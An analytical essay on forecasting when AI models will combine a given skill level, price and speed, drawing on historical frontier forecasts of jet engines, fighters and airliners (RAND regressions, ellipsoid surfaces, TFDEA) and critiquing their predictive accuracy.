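# Forecasting AI capability as a frontier of cost, speed and skill

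## What a frontier forecast predicts and what a benchmark trend predicts

Technology forecasting means estimating what a machine or technique will be able to do, when, and how fast its use will spread. *Existing Technology Forecasting Methodologies*, a survey by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, dates the field's start as a structured discipline to the years after the Second World War, when US officials wanted to identify the technologies that would matter militarily. Some forecasting methods rely on expert opinion. In others, the forecaster fits a curve to past measurements and extends it to predict a future date.

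In artificial intelligence, the trend is usually the best score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks that many models attempt. Single-benchmark extrapolation extends that trend to predict when models will reach a given score, but it leaves out the cost of reaching it. For many harmful skills, the cost is the main concern. A model that needs a week of computing and a six-figure bill to break into a company's network mainly threatens companies with well-funded attackers, but everyone with a network is at risk if a model that anyone can download can do it in ten minutes for a dollar a try.

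The question is when a harmful skill will become cheap, fast and widely available at once, and which kind of forecast can predict that date. A frontier forecast tries to predict it directly, by estimating when a product will first offer a stated combination of skill, price, speed and any other relevant attributes. Forecasters were already applying this approach to aircraft engines in the 1970s.

### Attributes, frontiers and lags

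An attribute is any measurable property of a product. For an AI model, the obvious ones are its score on a test, its price per task, the time it takes and its size. Companies charge for language models by the token, a fragment of text. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) estimates that three words make about four tokens. Price per task is a better attribute than price per token, because a model with cheap tokens can still be expensive to use if it generates thousands of them to produce an answer.

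One product dominates another when it is at least as good on every attribute and better on at least one. The frontier is the set of products that no other product dominates. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) draw this frontier for language models using two attributes, the score on a benchmark and the price of running it. They reasonably argue that a cost-conscious buyer will choose the cheapest model that does the job.

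The frontier moves outward as models improve, and we can track it in two ways. One is to track the price at fixed skill, which is the lowest price at which anyone can buy a given level of skill. The other is to fix the budget and track the skill it buys. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, call these the access effect and the performance effect. They were writing about the cost of training a model, not of using one, but the same reasoning applies to both. In their example, training a program to sort the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test set, with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

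A trend in best scores doesn't measure either effect, because the budget can vary from one score to the next. Gundlach and colleagues mention that OpenAI spent about $3,000 a task to run its o3 model at high effort on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract puzzles. A chart of best scores plots that result the same way as one that cost far less.

Pilz and colleagues expect dangerous skills to appear first in the models of the biggest spenders and to spread as costs fall. The lag is the time between a capability first appearing in any model and first appearing in a cheaper, smaller or open-weight one. An open-weight model's developer has published its parameters, so anyone with the hardware can run it and modify it, including by removing its safeguards.

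The length of a lag depends on who is waiting, though. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a mathematical model of what follows when a developer keeps a powerful system back, gives sophisticated attackers and scattered defenders separate waiting times for an adequate substitute. A state agency may be able to steal the parameters, train a copy on the system's outputs or use a comparable foreign release, so its lag may be close to zero. A hospital with two people in its IT department has to wait for a substitute it can buy or download.

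### What counts as cheap

"Cheap" means little without a stated budget. RAND sorted attackers on computer systems into five classes by the resources behind a single operation, and *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) uses the same classes. The lowest class is an amateur with several days and up to $1,000. The next is a lone professional with several weeks and $10,000, followed by a criminal syndicate with about ten experienced people, several months and $1 million. Leading state agencies spend up to $10 million on standard operations, and the most capable states will spend as much as $1 billion on the few they care about most.

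RAND drew up the classes to rate threats to AI companies' secrets, so they fit other crimes only loosely, but they give each type of attacker a budget in dollars. If the cost of a task falls from $20 to $1, the amateur's $1,000 budget buys 1,000 tasks instead of 50. An attack that needs a few hundred attempts, which only a professional could afford before, is then within the amateur's budget. The budgets are less informative at the top of the scale because, as RAND points out, states reuse tools they have already built, so their next attack costs much less than the full budget suggests.

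AI companies also publish capability thresholds at which they undertake to add precautions, and some of these have mentioned cost. Both cyberattack thresholds in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) did. A model reached one if it could "drastically reduce the cost" of complete attacks on poorly defended organisations. It reached the other if its help with high-impact attacks cut the cost or resources they needed by "an order of magnitude or more". A frontier forecaster can divide the current cost of such an attack by ten and estimate when a model will first deliver it at that price.

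Seven months later, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025) no longer mentioned cost in its cyber criteria. It has a single cyber threshold, enough help with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) keeps that wording. Expected harm presumably depends on how many people can afford to attack, so cost may still be an implicit factor, but an outsider cannot infer a price from the threshold. Google still includes cost in its threshold for automating AI research, which a model reaches when it can do the work of any Google team that improves AI "with approximately comparable all-inclusive costs". For chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, Google refers to "low to medium resourced actors" but gives no figure for their resources. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2* likewise separates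 high-skill from low-skill attackers and sets its thresholds by how much a model helps them.

### Four models and one target

The two kinds of forecast can differ widely, as an invented example shows. Suppose four models are on sale and someone has run all of them on the same tasks.

| Model | Score | Price per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | $20 | 30 minutes |
| B | 60% | $2 | 10 minutes |
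| C | 55% | $5 | 15 minutes |
| D | 30% | $0.10 | 1 minute |

B dominates C because it scores higher, costs less and finishes sooner, so nobody choosing on these attributes alone would take C. A, B and D make up the frontier. A has the best score, D is the cheapest and fastest, and B scores higher than D and costs less than A. Which models are on the frontier depends on which attributes are compared. If C were open-weight and B were not, a buyer who wanted to work unobserved would have a reason to prefer C, and C would join the frontier.

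Now set a target of 75%, for at most $1 a task, within 20 minutes. A forecaster who has only the benchmark trend looks at the best score, finds A at 80%, and concludes that the date for 75% has already passed. That is correct, but it is the date of something else. On the frontier the only model with enough skill is A, and A is 20 times too dear. If the price at fixed skill falls by a constant factor *r* each year, the wait in years is

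*t* = ln(20) / ln(*r*)

which comes to about 1.3 years if prices fall tenfold a year and 1.9 years if they fall fivefold. (Those are roughly the ends of the range that Gundlach and colleagues measured for language models.) The sum takes for granted that A's successors will also get from 30 minutes down to 20 in the meantime.

Real models show the same pattern. *cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) measured the time and cost of AI agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. Its tests included OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of long tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, on a high reasoning setting, scored 75.0% and took about 15 minutes per task, at a cost of $7.39. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, on a medium setting, scored 59.9% for $2.91, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, on its minimal setting, scored 34.0% for an estimated $0.39. Astra meets the invented target's requirements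 for skill and speed but costs about seven times the target price. At the same two rates of decline, its cost would reach that price in about ten or fifteen months.

### Why the latest of several dates is only a lower bound

Forecasting each attribute separately and taking the latest date can give a date that is too early. In the four-model example, A is past 75%, D costs ten cents, and B, C and D all finish within 20 minutes. Some model already meets each condition, so the latest date is in the past, even though no available model meets all three.

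The shortcut does give a lower bound on the date. A model that meets the whole target also meets each condition, so it cannot arrive before the last condition is met. It can easily arrive later, and will if the models that meet one condition do so by giving up another. D, for example, is cheap but fails most of the tasks.

A more careful forecaster would hold the skill fixed and ask separately when 75% will cost $1 and when it will take 20 minutes. Suppose the answers are 1.3 years and one year. After 1.3 years, two successors to A might be on the market, one that costs $1 and takes 40 minutes and another that costs $4 and takes 15 minutes. Both forecasts would be correct, but neither model would meet the target on both cost and time. Companies that run models can charge more for faster service by giving each customer more hardware, or save money by making customers wait. Gundlach and colleagues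 recorded only the lowest price offered for each model, to limit the effect of this trade-off on their data, so their rate of price decline can't be used to predict speed. The 1.3 years in the example is therefore also an earliest date, unless speed improves alongside price. To estimate when the target will actually be met, a forecaster has to model the frontier as a surface that includes these trade-offs and estimate when that surface will reach the target.

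The bound is looser when the attributes trade off more strongly against each other, but they do not always trade off. On the original OSWorld, a set of shorter desktop tasks, Aggarwal and colleagues found that Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview scored 33.6% in 492 seconds on a low reasoning setting and 57.6% in 268 seconds on a medium one, because more reasoning per step meant fewer futile steps. Separate forecasts lose little when skill and speed improve together like this.

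Across models, though, cost, speed and skill clearly conflict. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did OSWorld tasks for about a cent and scored 61.8%. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 91.6% but needed 11 cents and 127 seconds. Astra on its low setting took 90 seconds but scored slightly less, 90.8%. Requiring wide availability adds a similar constraint. The open-weight Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, matched one of Astra's OSWorld scores but took 4.4 times longer, and no open-weight model in the comparison reached the frontier. The date when an open model first reaches a given score is therefore only the earliest possible date for a fast open model with that score.

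Considering factors one at a time can also make a forecaster too cautious. According to the National Academies, early forecasts of the personal computer, the mobile phone and the internet underestimated the market because forecasters did not imagine falling prices and network effects working together. These errors were about demand for a product, not when it would exist, so they do not contradict the lower bound. But they are a reason not to assume that use will spread slowly once a combination is on sale.

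### How to judge a forecast

Both kinds of forecast give a date that can be checked against what happened. The standard check is a hold-out test, in which forecasters fit the method to data up to a cut-off and score its forecasts against later data. The date error is the gap between the forecast date and the actual one. If a method fitted to data up to January 2025 predicts that a model will meet the target in July 2026, and one does so in March 2026, the forecast was four months late. For a harmful skill, a forecast that is four months late is worse than one that is four months early, although people stop listening to a forecaster who is always early.

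A benchmark trend predicts when a model will reach a given score. As a forecast of when that skill will be available at the required cost and speed, its date will be too early by the length of the lag between the two. A fair test should therefore include a version of the trend that adds a fixed allowance for the lag, such as a year. If this version is as accurate as the full frontier forecast, collecting prices and times for every model has not improved the forecast.

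A forecast also needs more than a small error. The National Academies hold that a better measure is whether anyone can act on it, and that it succeeds if the decisions based on it turn out better than they would have without it. Acting against a harmful skill takes time. Pilz and colleagues argue that defence depends on the time between when a large developer discovers a dangerous capability and when malicious or careless actors gain it. Google makes some allowance for this in its current framework by setting "alert thresholds", which are meant to flag that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. It may adjust them if progress is fast enough to use up its "safety buffer".

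Suppose a forecast puts the target 1.3 years away, and the method's past errors run to about six months in either direction. Defenders should then plan on 0.8 years, a little under ten months. That is enough warning if software companies and their customers need six months to find and patch the weak points. If they need a year, it is too short, and halving the error would make it just long enough. The benchmark trend has an advantage here, because A's 80% score already provides a warning without any price data. Defenders who began patching the day A came out would have had all the time until the target was reached. But they would also have had to start patching against every other skill with a high score, including those whose price was never going to fall far enough to matter.

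## Aircraft, 1960s to 1990s: regression surfaces for engines and fighters

No single measurement shows how advanced a jet engine is. A designer can get more thrust by accepting more weight, so an engine that beats its predecessor on one attribute may be worse on another. In the early 1970s, Arthur Alexander and J. R. Nelson of the RAND Corporation used dates as a common scale. They fitted a regression to existing engines that estimated each engine's date from its attributes. The equation gives a date for any combination of attributes, including ones nobody has built yet.

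A frontier forecast has to supply such a date. But most of the evidence for these equations shows how well they fit engines and aircraft that already existed, and much less of it shows whether they can predict later ones.

### Dating an engine from its attributes

Nelson (1979), in *An Approach to the Life-Cycle Analysis of Aircraft Turbine Engines*, gives a refined version of the equation, which he fitted to 26 American military engines from the years 1942 to 1972. The date is the quarter in which an engine passed a 150-hour qualification test, counting from October 1942, when the first American turbojet aircraft flew:

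*date* = −856.4 + 110.10 ln *T* + 11.41 ln *P* − 26.08 ln *W* − 16.02 ln *F* + 18.37 ln *M*

*T* is the highest temperature at the turbine inlet, in degrees Rankine (Fahrenheit-sized degrees above absolute zero). *P* is the engine's pressure ratio multiplied by the greatest dynamic pressure in its flight envelope. *W* is weight in pounds, *F* is the fuel burned per hour for each pound of thrust, and *M* is maximum thrust in pounds. Nelson tried many other variables, but they added little.

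Hotter, lighter and more economical engines get later dates, as expected. Raising the turbine temperature by 1% makes the date about three months later, and cutting the weight by 10% makes it about eight months later. An engine that is 10% lighter and runs 2.5% cooler therefore has about the same date. On logarithmic scales, all combinations of characteristics with the same date lie on a plane, which moves outward each quarter. Nelson thought time could stand in for technical progress because progress had been fairly steady overall, despite spurts in particular areas.

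The gap between an engine's predicted and actual dates measures how advanced it was for its time. General Electric's J79 passed its test in late 1956, three years before the late 1959 date predicted from its attributes. Continental's J69, a small engine with 920 pounds of thrust, was almost three years behind its predicted date. Continental's customer may have wanted something that the equation leaves out, so the delay doesn't necessarily mean that its engineers were slow.

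Nelson added 11 commercial engines to the data and found them about two and a half years behind the military ones. He attributed the lag to the airlines' higher reliability goals. Reliability is not one of the five attributes, so an engine that gives up some performance for it looks late. Nelson also followed 13 military engines through later improvements. As he expected, all of them advanced more slowly than the trend, because their designers had to work around existing hardware.

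A regression plane runs through the middle of its data, with some engines ahead of it and others behind, so it is not strictly a frontier. The equation gives the date at which a typical new engine would have a given set of attributes, and the first engine to have them will usually appear earlier. The difference matters to anyone who needs to know how soon a rival could have such an engine, though it may not matter to an air force planning its own purchases.

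The equation also omits price. RAND wanted to estimate what new engines would cost, and it treated cost as a result of how far ahead of its time an engine was. *Relating Technology to Acquisition Costs* (Nelson and Timson, 1974) found that adding the predicted date to the usual variables improved cost estimates. In Nelson's later equations, an engine further ahead of the trend costs more to develop. This is a sensible way to budget for one engine, but it cannot predict when a given level of performance will reach a given price. That would require including price as one of the attributes in the equation.

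### What one Mach number is worth

Joseph Martino applied the same idea to American jet fighters in 1993, using the year of first flight as the date. He had 17 characteristics but only 26 aircraft. Many of the characteristics rose together, so he kept four. *Predicting U.S. Jet Fighter Aircraft Introductions from 1944 to 1982* (Inman, Anderson and Harmon, 2006) reproduces his equation, which starts from 1938.74 and adds a number of years for each unit of each characteristic. The paper also refits the equation to the fighters that flew before 1960, for a hold-out test.

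| Attribute | Years per unit, Martino | Amount worth one Mach number, Martino | Years per unit, pre-1960 refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum Mach number | 5.431 | 1 | 6.894 |
| Flying hours between failures | 4.036 | 1.3 hours | 4.028 |
| Payload, pounds | 0.002 | about 2,700 pounds | 0.00269 |
| Range of missiles that reach beyond sight, miles | 0.178 | 31 miles | 0.342 |

Mach 1 is the speed of sound. If two fighters are alike except that one reaches Mach 2 and the other only Mach 1, Martino's equation puts the faster one 5.4 years later. A designer who gives up half a Mach number can stay level by adding about 15 miles of missile range. (The payload figure is rough, because its coefficient has only one significant digit.)

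These exchange rates depend on which aircraft are in the data. In the pre-1960 refit, an increase of one in Mach number is worth 6.9 years, or 20 miles of missile range. A mile of missile range is worth nearly twice as much as in Martino's fit. Some of the difference may be chance, because there are so few aircraft, but air forces' priorities also changed over those decades. Either way, a forecaster in 1960 would have had to apply the earlier rates to aircraft designed under later ones.

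Martino compared the regression with a scoring model, which combines attributes into a single score using weights chosen by experts. He found the two about equally accurate but slightly preferred the scoring model because it could include many more attributes. The F-5E shows why this appealed to him. It flew earlier than either method predicted and looks very advanced on the regression's four attributes, but its designers achieved this by sacrificing range, which the regression left out. Its range of 120 miles was the shortest of the aircraft that Inman and colleagues examined.

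Results based on expert weights are sensitive to the weights chosen, and experts' views of what matters in a fighter will change. Inman and colleagues point out that the weights also make the method hard to test on past data, because anyone expert enough to weight the attributes of a 1960 fighter also knows what happened after 1960. Martino's finding that the two methods performed alike therefore concerns how well they describe fighters that had already flown.

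### Curved surfaces

On a plane, the rate of exchange between two attributes never changes. Real designs rarely behave like that, since the last few percent of any attribute tend to be the most expensive. Dodson and Graver had already proposed a curved surface in 1969, three years before Alexander and Nelson's first report. Greer (1988), in *A Method for Estimating and Controlling the Cost of Extending Technology*, describes how it works. The forecaster chooses attributes for which a higher value is harder to achieve, takes a group of recent products, and fits an ellipsoid around the origin that passes as close to them as possible. With two attributes, the curve is

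(*x*/*a*)² + (*y*/*b*)² = 1

where *a* and *b* are the highest values that each attribute could reach if the designer gave up the other entirely. Suppose a product has 60% of the maximum *x* and 80% of the maximum *y*. Raising *x* to 80% brings *y* down to 60%, a fair swap. Going on to 100% takes *y* all the way to zero. A more advanced product lies outside the curve, and its distance beyond it, along a line from the origin, measures the advance.

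Dodson thought the ellipsoid suitable only where every attribute approaches an upper limit, and recommended a flat surface otherwise. In 1970 he fitted a flat surface to seven missile propulsion systems from 1951–55 and compared it with rocket motors from 1957–61. The later motors lay progressively further above the surface. It passed this test on new data, but passing only required ranking later motors above earlier ones, and the surface did not give a date for any motor.

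Lim and Anderson (2016), in *Technology Trajectory Mapping Using Data Envelopment Analysis*, raise that objection and also a more basic one, that the rate at which one attribute trades off against another is determined by the shape the forecaster chose in advance, when it should be determined by the data. If real engines trade thrust for weight evenly up to some point and then hardly at all, an ellipsoid will smooth out that abrupt change. The objection holds even though Lim and Anderson were promoting a rival method.

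In his 2006 dissertation, *A Formulation of Multidimensional Growth Models for the Assessment and Forecast*, Travis Danner tried to restore dates to frontier forecasting. Forecasters often assume that a single attribute follows a growth curve, rising over time and levelling off as it nears a limit. Danner observes that such a curve is itself a frontier, between the attribute and time. He joined the growth curves of all the attributes into one surface, with time as an extra dimension. Fixing the date gives an equal-time frontier, which shows the combinations of attributes possible at that date. Fixing all the attributes but one gives the growth curve of the remaining one. In principle, a forecaster can look up the date at which the surface reaches a target combination.

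Lim and Anderson object that the model adds up the time each attribute takes to approach its limit, which requires the attributes to be statistically independent. In a complicated product, one improvement often affects several attributes at once. A better turbine alloy might allow both more thrust and less weight, and a model that counts those as separate advances will misjudge which combinations are possible and when. Danner's model does represent trade-offs at a given date, as he intended, but it has more trouble with attributes that improve together.

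### The engine equation thirty years on

RAND's *Military Jet Engine Acquisition* (Younossi, Arena and colleagues, 2002) re-estimated the engine equation on a much larger dataset of 105 engines. Temperature and pressure still mattered, but the coefficients on weight, fuel consumption and thrust were no longer distinguishable from zero. Those on fuel consumption and thrust had also changed sign, so the new equation, taken literally, gave a less powerful engine a later date.

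Powerful engines are heavy, and the correlation between thrust and weight (both in logarithms) was 0.91. Temperature and pressure had a correlation of 0.85. A regression cannot reliably separate the effects of attributes that rise together. The dates it predicts may still be reasonable for an engine with the usual proportions, but they are least trustworthy for unusual combinations, which are the main reason to forecast a frontier.

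The comparison with Nelson's equation is imperfect because Younossi and colleagues had no figures for dynamic pressure, so they used the pressure ratio alone, and because they counted improved versions of an engine as separate observations. Even so, the new equation's typical error was about five and a half years on the engines they had fitted it to, and the errors were larger at later dates. The fit was better when they used only 18 all-new turbofans (engines in which a fan drives part of the air around the core). Temperature and weight then explained 91% of the variation in the logarithm of the date, but the remaining error was about 11% of the time since 1942, or more than five years for an engine of the early 1990s.

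Younossi and colleagues also tried one equation for all their turbofans, both new designs and improved versions of existing ones. It predicted dates slightly too late for the old engines and too early for the recent ones. They suggest that engineers may have turned to other goals, such as less noise and cleaner exhaust, or that the government had started to prefer modest improvements to revolutionary designs. In either case, an engine could look late even though its makers had done what their customers asked.

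RAND had based its cost work on the gap between predicted and actual dates, so the gap should have been related to how hard an engine was to develop. But across 48 engines, it explained less than 2% of the variation in development time. Greer had found a much stronger link for satellites. His measure of technical advance, which used an ellipsoid, and two related measures together explained 79% of the variation in development time, though he had at most 18 satellites and was also fitting past data. Younossi and colleagues relied on simpler variables for engines, such as the hours of full-scale testing and whether the design was new. Their equations for development cost and time still had such large errors that they advised using them only at the concept stage.

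Alexander had lost confidence in the approach well before then. In *Measuring Technological Change of Heterogeneous Products*, Alexander and Mitchell (1984) fitted equations to milling machines, airliners and turbine engines. They concluded that product characteristics were not a reliable measure of technological change, because too many relevant variables were missing. They had the same doubt about hedonic price indexes, which use characteristics to adjust prices for quality.

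### Airliners

Airliners provide a small but real test of prediction. Lamb (2009), in *Exploring Commercial Airplane Introduction with Multiple Regression*, collected data on 24 long-range models and fitted an equation to the first 16, which entered service between 1965 and 1996. She dropped most of the attributes because they were too closely related to one another, and kept range and the percentage of the structure made of composite materials. Each extra 1,000 km of range added three years to the predicted date, and each extra percentage point of composites added 0.88 years.

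She then used the equation to date the other eight models, which appeared between 1997 and 2007, with an average error of 4.6 years. The equation dated the Airbus A340-500 to 2005, two years late, but it dated the Boeing 777-300 to 1985, 13 years before it carried passengers. Lamb judged the model valid because a statistical test found no significant difference between the forecast and actual dates. With eight aircraft, such a test would detect only a large and consistent bias, and it is a poor guide to the size of the errors. Assigning all eight models the same year, any year between 1998 and 2006, would have produced a smaller average error.

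Four of the eight forecast dates were in 1996 or earlier, so they had passed before the data for the fit ended. Such a date can mean that manufacturers could have built the aircraft sooner but chose not to. Lamb explains the 777-300 in roughly this way, saying that Boeing did not initially aim it at very long routes. If so, the equation estimates when an aircraft became possible, and a forecaster who wants its launch date also needs to know what airlines will buy.

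Lamb refitted the equation to all 24 aircraft models and applied it to three that were still in development. It predicted the Boeing 787 for about 2035, when Boeing was planning on 2010, and the Airbus A350 for about 2026, when the plan was 2013. The 787 was carrying passengers by the end of 2011 and the A350 by early 2015. Composites had risen from nothing to 25% of the structure over four decades, but they made up 50% of the 787. The new fit added 0.92 years for each percentage point, so that jump alone added 23 years to the 787's forecast.

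*Forecasting airplane technologies* (Lamb, Daim and Anderson, 2010), the published version of the study, warns that airliners are harder to forecast than military aircraft because so many outside factors affect the decision to launch one. That is probably true, but it does not explain the error in the 787's forecast. Boeing changed how it built aircraft, and an equation that assumed composites would keep improving at their old rate could not account for that change.

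## Fighter aircraft, 2001 to 2006: a frontier without fixed weights

Martino's equation sets a fixed rate for trading one attribute against another, whatever the fighter is for. In 2001 Timothy Anderson, Lane Inman and K. Hollingsworth presented a method that needs no such rate. They named it technology forecasting using data envelopment analysis (TFDEA) and tried it first on database systems. Charnes, Cooper and Rhodes had introduced data envelopment analysis in 1978 to compare the efficiency of organisations that turn several inputs into several outputs.

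TFDEA applies the same comparison to products and adds their dates. The forecaster measures how far a proposed product is ahead of the best mix of earlier ones, estimates how fast the frontier has moved, and uses that rate to convert the lead into years.

### Scoring a product against a mix of older ones

Suppose an analyst has data on two old fighters, P and Q. P first flew in 1954, reaches Mach 2 and carries 4,000 pounds. Q first flew in 1958, reaches Mach 1 and carries 8,000 pounds. A proposed fighter would reach Mach 2 and carry 8,000 pounds. On paper, an equal mix of P and Q reaches Mach 1.5 and carries 6,000 pounds, which is 75% of the new design's speed and payload. Any other mix does worse on speed or payload, so the new design's score, *φ*, is 0.75.

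With more products and attributes, a computer finds the best mix by linear programming, which maximises a quantity subject to a set of linear conditions:

maximise *φ*, subject to

Σ *λⱼyᵣⱼ* ≥ *φyᵣ* for every attribute *r*

Σ *λⱼxᵢⱼ* ≤ *xᵢ* for every input *i*

Σ *λⱼ* = 1, with every *λⱼ* ≥ 0

Here *λⱼ* is the share of old product *j* in the mix, *yᵣⱼ* is its value on attribute *r*, and *yᵣ* is the new product's value on that attribute. The *x* terms are inputs, such as price, and the mix may not use more of them than the new product does. Only products released by the cut-off date can enter the mix. Inman and colleagues had no input for their fighters, so they set it to 1 for every aircraft. They used the four attributes in Martino's equation.

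A score of 1 puts a product on the frontier. A score above 1 means some mix of products beats it. A product with *φ* = 1.5, for example, would have to improve by 50% on every attribute to reach the frontier. A score below 1 means the product is ahead of everything in the data. This frontier is slightly harder to reach than one made up of all the products that no single rival dominates. For example, a third old fighter with a speed of Mach 1.4 and a payload of 5,500 pounds would beat P on payload and Q on speed, but it would fall behind an equal mix of the two.

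The linear program in effect scores each product with whichever attribute weights favour it most, so it has no fixed rate of exchange between speed and payload. A fast fighter gets credit mainly for speed and a heavy one mainly for payload. The method therefore also avoids the problem that correlated attributes cause in regression, which made RAND's later engine equation so unstable.

### Turning the score into a date

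The 2006 version of TFDEA counts a new product's lead from the effective date, which is the average release date of the products in the mix, weighted by their shares. In the example, the effective date is 1956, halfway between the release dates of P and Q. The forecaster could also count from the last year of the data, but the aircraft in the mix may be several years old by then.

The next step is to estimate the yearly rate of change, *γ*, from products that were on the frontier when they appeared and have since fallen behind. *Choosing Effective Dates From Multiple Optima in Technology Forecasting* (Lim, Anderson and Inman, 2014) gives the figures for each fighter. The F-80 was on the frontier in 1944. By 1960 its score was 1.680, against a mix with an effective date of 1957.2. The frontier had therefore moved outward by 68% in 13.2 years, so the yearly rate is 1.680 to the power of 1/13.2,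 or about 1.040. The average rate for the F-80 and five other fighters is 1.069, or 6.9% a year.

If the frontier keeps moving at that rate, the new product should arrive at

*t* = *t*_eff + ln(1/*φ*) / ln *γ*

The best mix of fighters from before 1960 reached only 30% of the F-15's performance, so *φ* = 0.3000, and the effective date was 1956.00. Dividing the logarithm of 1/0.3 (1.204) by the logarithm of 1.069 (about 0.067) gives a wait of 17.97 years and a forecast of 1973.97. The F-15 first flew in 1972.

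The rates behind the 6.9% average vary widely. The F-89's was only 2.6% a year, and the F-94's was 12.4%. The F-89's rate alone would have given a forecast of 2002 for the F-15, and the F-94's would have given 1966. Half of the 12 early fighters that Lim and colleagues list were still on the frontier in 1960, so they had no rate to include in the average.

### The test from 1960

Inman and colleagues imagine an American defence analyst at the start of 1960 who has data on earlier fighters and the specifications of seven future ones. They forecast when each of the seven would first fly, using TFDEA and Martino's regression, which they refitted to fighters from before 1960. In the table, errors in brackets are in years, and a minus sign means the forecast was too early.

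| Fighter | First flight | *φ* | TFDEA forecast | Regression forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-4E | 1967 | 0.5859 | 1964.04 (−3.0) | 1959.25 (−7.8) |
| F-14 | 1971 | 0.2000 | 1977.02 (+6.0) | 1962.61 (−8.4) |
| F-5E | 1971 | 0.2000 | 1978.02 (+7.0) | 1976.31 (+5.3) |
| F-15 | 1972 | 0.3000 | 1973.97 (+2.0) | 1967.64 (−4.4) |
| F-16 | 1974 | 0.3285 | 1971.81 (−2.2) | 1967.82 (−6.2) |
| F-18 | 1978 | 0.2622 | 1976.36 (−1.6) | 1971.75 (−6.3) |
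| F-20 | 1982 | 0.2419 | 1977.76 (−4.2) | 1975.10 (−6.9) |

On average, TFDEA missed by 3.7 years and the regression by 6.4. TFDEA was closer for every fighter except the F-5E. The regression dated the F-4E to 1959, before the forecast was supposed to have been made. A paired test, which compares the two errors aircraft by aircraft, gives a p-value of 0.0085. If the methods were equally good, a gap this large in TFDEA's favour would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

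The p-values in the paper's text, 7% and 13.7%, do not match its table. They come from a conference version, *Improving Time to Market Forecasts* (2005), and match the table there. In that version, Inman, Anderson and Harmon counted from the 1959 frontier and rounded to whole years, and TFDEA's average error was 4.4 years. They evidently updated the table for 2006 but left the old sentence in.

The 2006 paper also says that 19 fighters flew before 1960, and the regression statistics confirm that number. Lim and colleagues list only 12 but reproduce the same TFDEA forecasts. Either the other seven never reached the frontier or only the regression used them.

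Even the corrected p-value is weaker evidence than it looks. A forecaster wants to know how the method will do on the next product, and for that purpose the seven fighters are a small sample, although Inman and colleagues find their results compelling because the seven are the whole population. The forecast errors are also related, because all seven forecasts use the same early aircraft and the same *γ*. If the frontier had sped up after 1960, all of TFDEA's forecasts would have been too late.

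It is more worrying that TFDEA did no better than a crude guess. The analyst in the scenario knows that the seven fighters will appear over the next 22 years. Guessing the middle of that period, 1971, for all seven would have given an average error of 3.7 years, the same as TFDEA's. The comparison is a little unfair because TFDEA had no such window, but an error of that size is not impressive when the aircraft all flew within 15 years of each other.

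Apart from the F-5E, the regression put the fighters in exactly the right order, whereas TFDEA put the F-14 after the F-15, F-16 and F-18, all of which flew later. Most of the regression's error was a consistent bias towards early dates. Adding five years to each of its forecasts would have cut the average error to 3.1 years, but nobody in 1960 could have known to do that. TFDEA did better in this test mainly because it got the overall pace about right.

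Inman and colleagues used both methods to predict only dates, taking the aircraft's specifications as given. This is a reasonable test of a frontier forecast, because the forecaster also starts from a stated target. It doesn't show that anyone in 1960 could have predicted the F-18's specifications. It also covers only designs that an air force or a manufacturer thought worth building, whereas a forecaster may have to date a combination of specifications that nobody ends up wanting.

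Both methods also benefited somewhat from hindsight in the choice of attributes. Martino picked the four partly through a statistical search over all his fighters, including the seven in the test. An analyst in 1960 might not have thought to include the range of missiles that can hit targets beyond sight.

### What the score leaves out

Scoring each product with its most favourable weights can let a single attribute decide the score. For any attribute, the score can't be higher than the best earlier value divided by the new product's value. A fighter with five times the missile range of any predecessor will therefore score 0.2 or less, even if it is no better in any other way. The F-14 and the F-5E both scored exactly 0.2000, which suggests that a single attribute decided each score. The regression, which added up all four attributes, dated the F-14 more than 14 years earlier than TFDEA did.

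Lim and Anderson found a more extreme case among flat-panel displays. Samsung's 570DX, a 57-inch outdoor panel from 2007, was still 51% ahead of the frontier formed by the other panels sold up to 2012. It was a specialised product, and ordinary panels had not matched its particular strengths after five years. A forecaster asked in 2006 when a panel with its specifications would appear would probably have named a year well after 2007.

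The F-5E flew seven years before its TFDEA forecast. Its designers had given up range, which neither method measured. Inman and colleagues suggest that TFDEA could include more attributes than a regression and so might account for such a weakness. But just adding range to the linear program would not have helped. Each new attribute is another condition the mix must meet, so it can lower *φ* or leave it unchanged, but not raise it. A lower *φ* means a later forecast, and the F-5E's was already too late. Its score would have stayed at 0.2, because every older fighter had a longer range and any mix of them would have met the new condition. Only the estimate of *γ* could have changed.

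The forecaster has to limit the weights to penalise a weakness, so that range affects every fighter's score. Inman and colleagues mention limiting weights for a different purpose, to keep the number of attributes manageable, and propose starting from Martino's expert weights. Such limits would bring back some of the judgement that TFDEA was meant to avoid, but they may still be the better choice when one attribute is easy to improve at the expense of the rest.

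Stealth causes the opposite problem. A fighter designed mainly to avoid radar will look ordinary on speed and payload, so its forecast date will be too early. Inman and colleagues expected that a model of fighters after 1982 would need a measure of radar profile, although secrecy would make the data hard to get. The forecast would then depend heavily on the scale of that measure. If a new design cut its radar reflection to a hundredth of the previous best, and the forecaster entered this as a hundredfold improvement, *φ* would be at most 0.01. At 6.9% a year, the forecast date would be about 69 years after the effective date.

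A later analysis of fighters shows how inaccurate the dates can be. *Technology Forecasting using Data Envelopment Analysis in Stata* (Lee and Lee, 2019) reports a rate of change of only 0.52% a year for American aircraft. The F-22A and the F-35A both score 0.900 against a frontier with an effective date of 1987, which implies that both first flew in about 2007. The F-35A is listed under 2007, but the F-22A is listed under 1997, ten years earlier than implied. Lee and Lee warn that the method loses accuracy when products improve in ways that the chosen attributes don't cover.

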